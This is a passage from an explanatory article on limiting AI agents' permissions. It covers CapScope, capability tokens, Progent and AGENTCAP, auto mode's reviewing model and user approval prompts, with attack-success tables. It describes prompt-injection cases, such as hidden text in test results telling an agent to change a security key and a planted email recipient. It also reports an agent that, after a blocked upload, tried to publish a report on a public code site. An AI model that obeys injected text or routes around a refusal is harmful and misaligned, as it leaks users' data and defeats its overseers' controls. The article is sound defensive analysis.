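The last point is mainly an argument against letting an agent check its own actions. Auto mode partly addresses this objection because a separate reviewer can block an action, but that reviewer is still a model and is sometimes wrong.

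In the invoice example, a fixed rule could allow the email only if both of these hold:

`recipient = the accountant's address`

`attachments ⊆ October's invoices`

The symbol ⊆ means that every attachment must be one of October's invoices. The rule would stop the agent from using the planted address or carelessly attaching the whole folder.

Someone still has to fill in the accountant's address. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that can help settle a question from a source that has the authority to approve something. A trusted company directory can show who the accountant is, but an invoice can't authorize a new recipient. If the directory is out of date, however, the code will send the invoices to the former accountant every time.

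Services could enforce such a limit through the access token. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested tokens that list the actions and resources a task requires. The service checks each request against the list. But the researchers wrote the lists by hand, and few users would do that for every task.

### How CapScope sets the limits

One way to avoid the handwork is to let a model draft the limits before it has read anything hostile. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built a system called CapScope that does this for coding agents. A main agent divides a job among helper agents, and the limits work as follows:

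1. Before any agent opens a file, a model receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts what the job will require, such as reading the project, editing its source code and running its tests.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as a ceiling for the whole job. It keeps the ceiling where the agents can't change it.
3. When the main agent assigns work, it requests permissions for the helper. The code grants only those that fall within the ceiling.
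4. Before every action, the code looks for a matching permission held by the agent that proposed it. If there is none, it refuses.

If a job turns out to need an extra permission, the system can ask the user to approve it. Bouras and colleagues turned this feature off for their tests.

The separate permissions in step 3 are important. Suppose one helper runs a program's tests, another repairs the code, and an attacker has hidden text in the test results telling the agent to change a security key. If both helpers shared one set of permissions, it would have to include editing, so the first helper could change the key. Under CapScope, the first helper can run tests but can't edit anything, and the second helper, which can edit, never reads the test results.

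Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three alternatives on five small repair jobs. They put hostile text in five different places and ran each combination three times, which gives 75 runs for each design:

| Design | Runs where the attack succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A standard list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
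| One set of permissions for the job | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The standard list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because it banned familiar dangers such as deleting whole folders, while the edits requested in the attacks were ordinary and might have been legitimate in another job. Emailing a known contact is just as ordinary, so a general list wouldn't protect the invoices either.

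Repairs took more than twice as long with CapScope as with no limits, partly because agents kept retrying actions it had refused. Two of its seven failed repairs failed because the model didn't predict a permission the job needed. All three successful attacks came through a file of project instructions that agents load automatically. According to Bouras and colleagues, an attack can still succeed if a helper has wider permissions than its task requires, or if hostile text influences which permissions the main agent requests for it. The tests used one model and small programs, so the figures may not hold for larger jobs.

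CapScope doesn't control where information goes once an agent has permission to read it. An agent allowed to read one file and write to another can copy data between them. The invoice job consists of reading documents and sending them on, so it would need the additional rule about recipients.

Other systems address parts of this. Progent checks every action against written rules about tools and their inputs, and a user must approve any change that loosens the rules. *AGENTCAP* (2026) matched Progent's protection in one set of tests while leaving the agent more useful. AGENTCAP can also forbid certain combinations of permissions, but a ban on combining the invoice folder with outgoing mail would block the manager's own request.

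### Rules that people can't or won't write

Some limits are hard to put into a form that code can check. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) studied the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code in plain language. In an automated count, the product's built-in permission controls could enforce only 16.6% of these instructions, and human checkers judged that figure too high. For example, an instruction never to publish secrets depends on what a file contains, but the controls match commands and locations.

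People can also write a rule that tells the assistant to ask them. Yan's third group set rules before the simulated day began. For spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information, each participant chose whether to allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

Participants who set their own rules blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or about 40%, which was worse than either of the other groups. Their rules let only 15 through, and they approved the other 133 when the assistant asked, as the rules required. They saw fewer prompts than people who had to approve everything, but they said yes more often. Yan can't tell why, and the categories were so broad that choosing "ask" may have been sensible. But for private information, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without interfering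 with the assigned tasks, and only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

A rule also has to cover other ways of reaching the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents commonly look for another route after a refusal. If a rule stops an agent from emailing an invoice, the agent might upload the file and send a link. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A reviewing model has an advantage over a fixed rule because it can recognise a leak by a route that nobody listed.

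Neither kind of check deals well with harm that builds up over many permitted steps. An agent allowed to read calendars, contacts and messages could work out that an employee is looking for another job, even if none of these shows it alone. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no method that limits how much an agent may piece together for a given task.

### Dividing the work

Existing products combine the three. Auto mode applies some fixed rules first, sends most of the remaining actions to the reviewing model, and asks the user when the agent keeps getting blocked. The reviewer should never approve sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Surapani and colleagues would similarly keep firm prohibitions in code and use risk estimates to decide when to ask a person.

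Asking a person as a last resort adds less safety than it might seem to. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only six of the commands that auto mode let through. If an action had needed both to approve it, the two together would have stopped:

`937 + 6 = 943 of 1,053 commands (89.6%)`

This probably understates what a person could add, since the testers had been answering prompts throughout the session, and someone who saw one prompt a day might read it properly. But even early in a session, the testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so fewer prompts aren't enough. The prompt also has to contain something the person can judge, and most people can judge an email address more easily than a line of code.

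The manager could approve the accountant's address the first time the agent uses it, and code could then allow October's invoices to go only to that address. Yan suggests a similar arrangement, in which repeated approvals for one recipient become a rule for that recipient, while new recipients still require a prompt. The manager would make one decision that depends on knowing the business, and the code would apply it every month. The rule should expire periodically, because the company may change accountants again.
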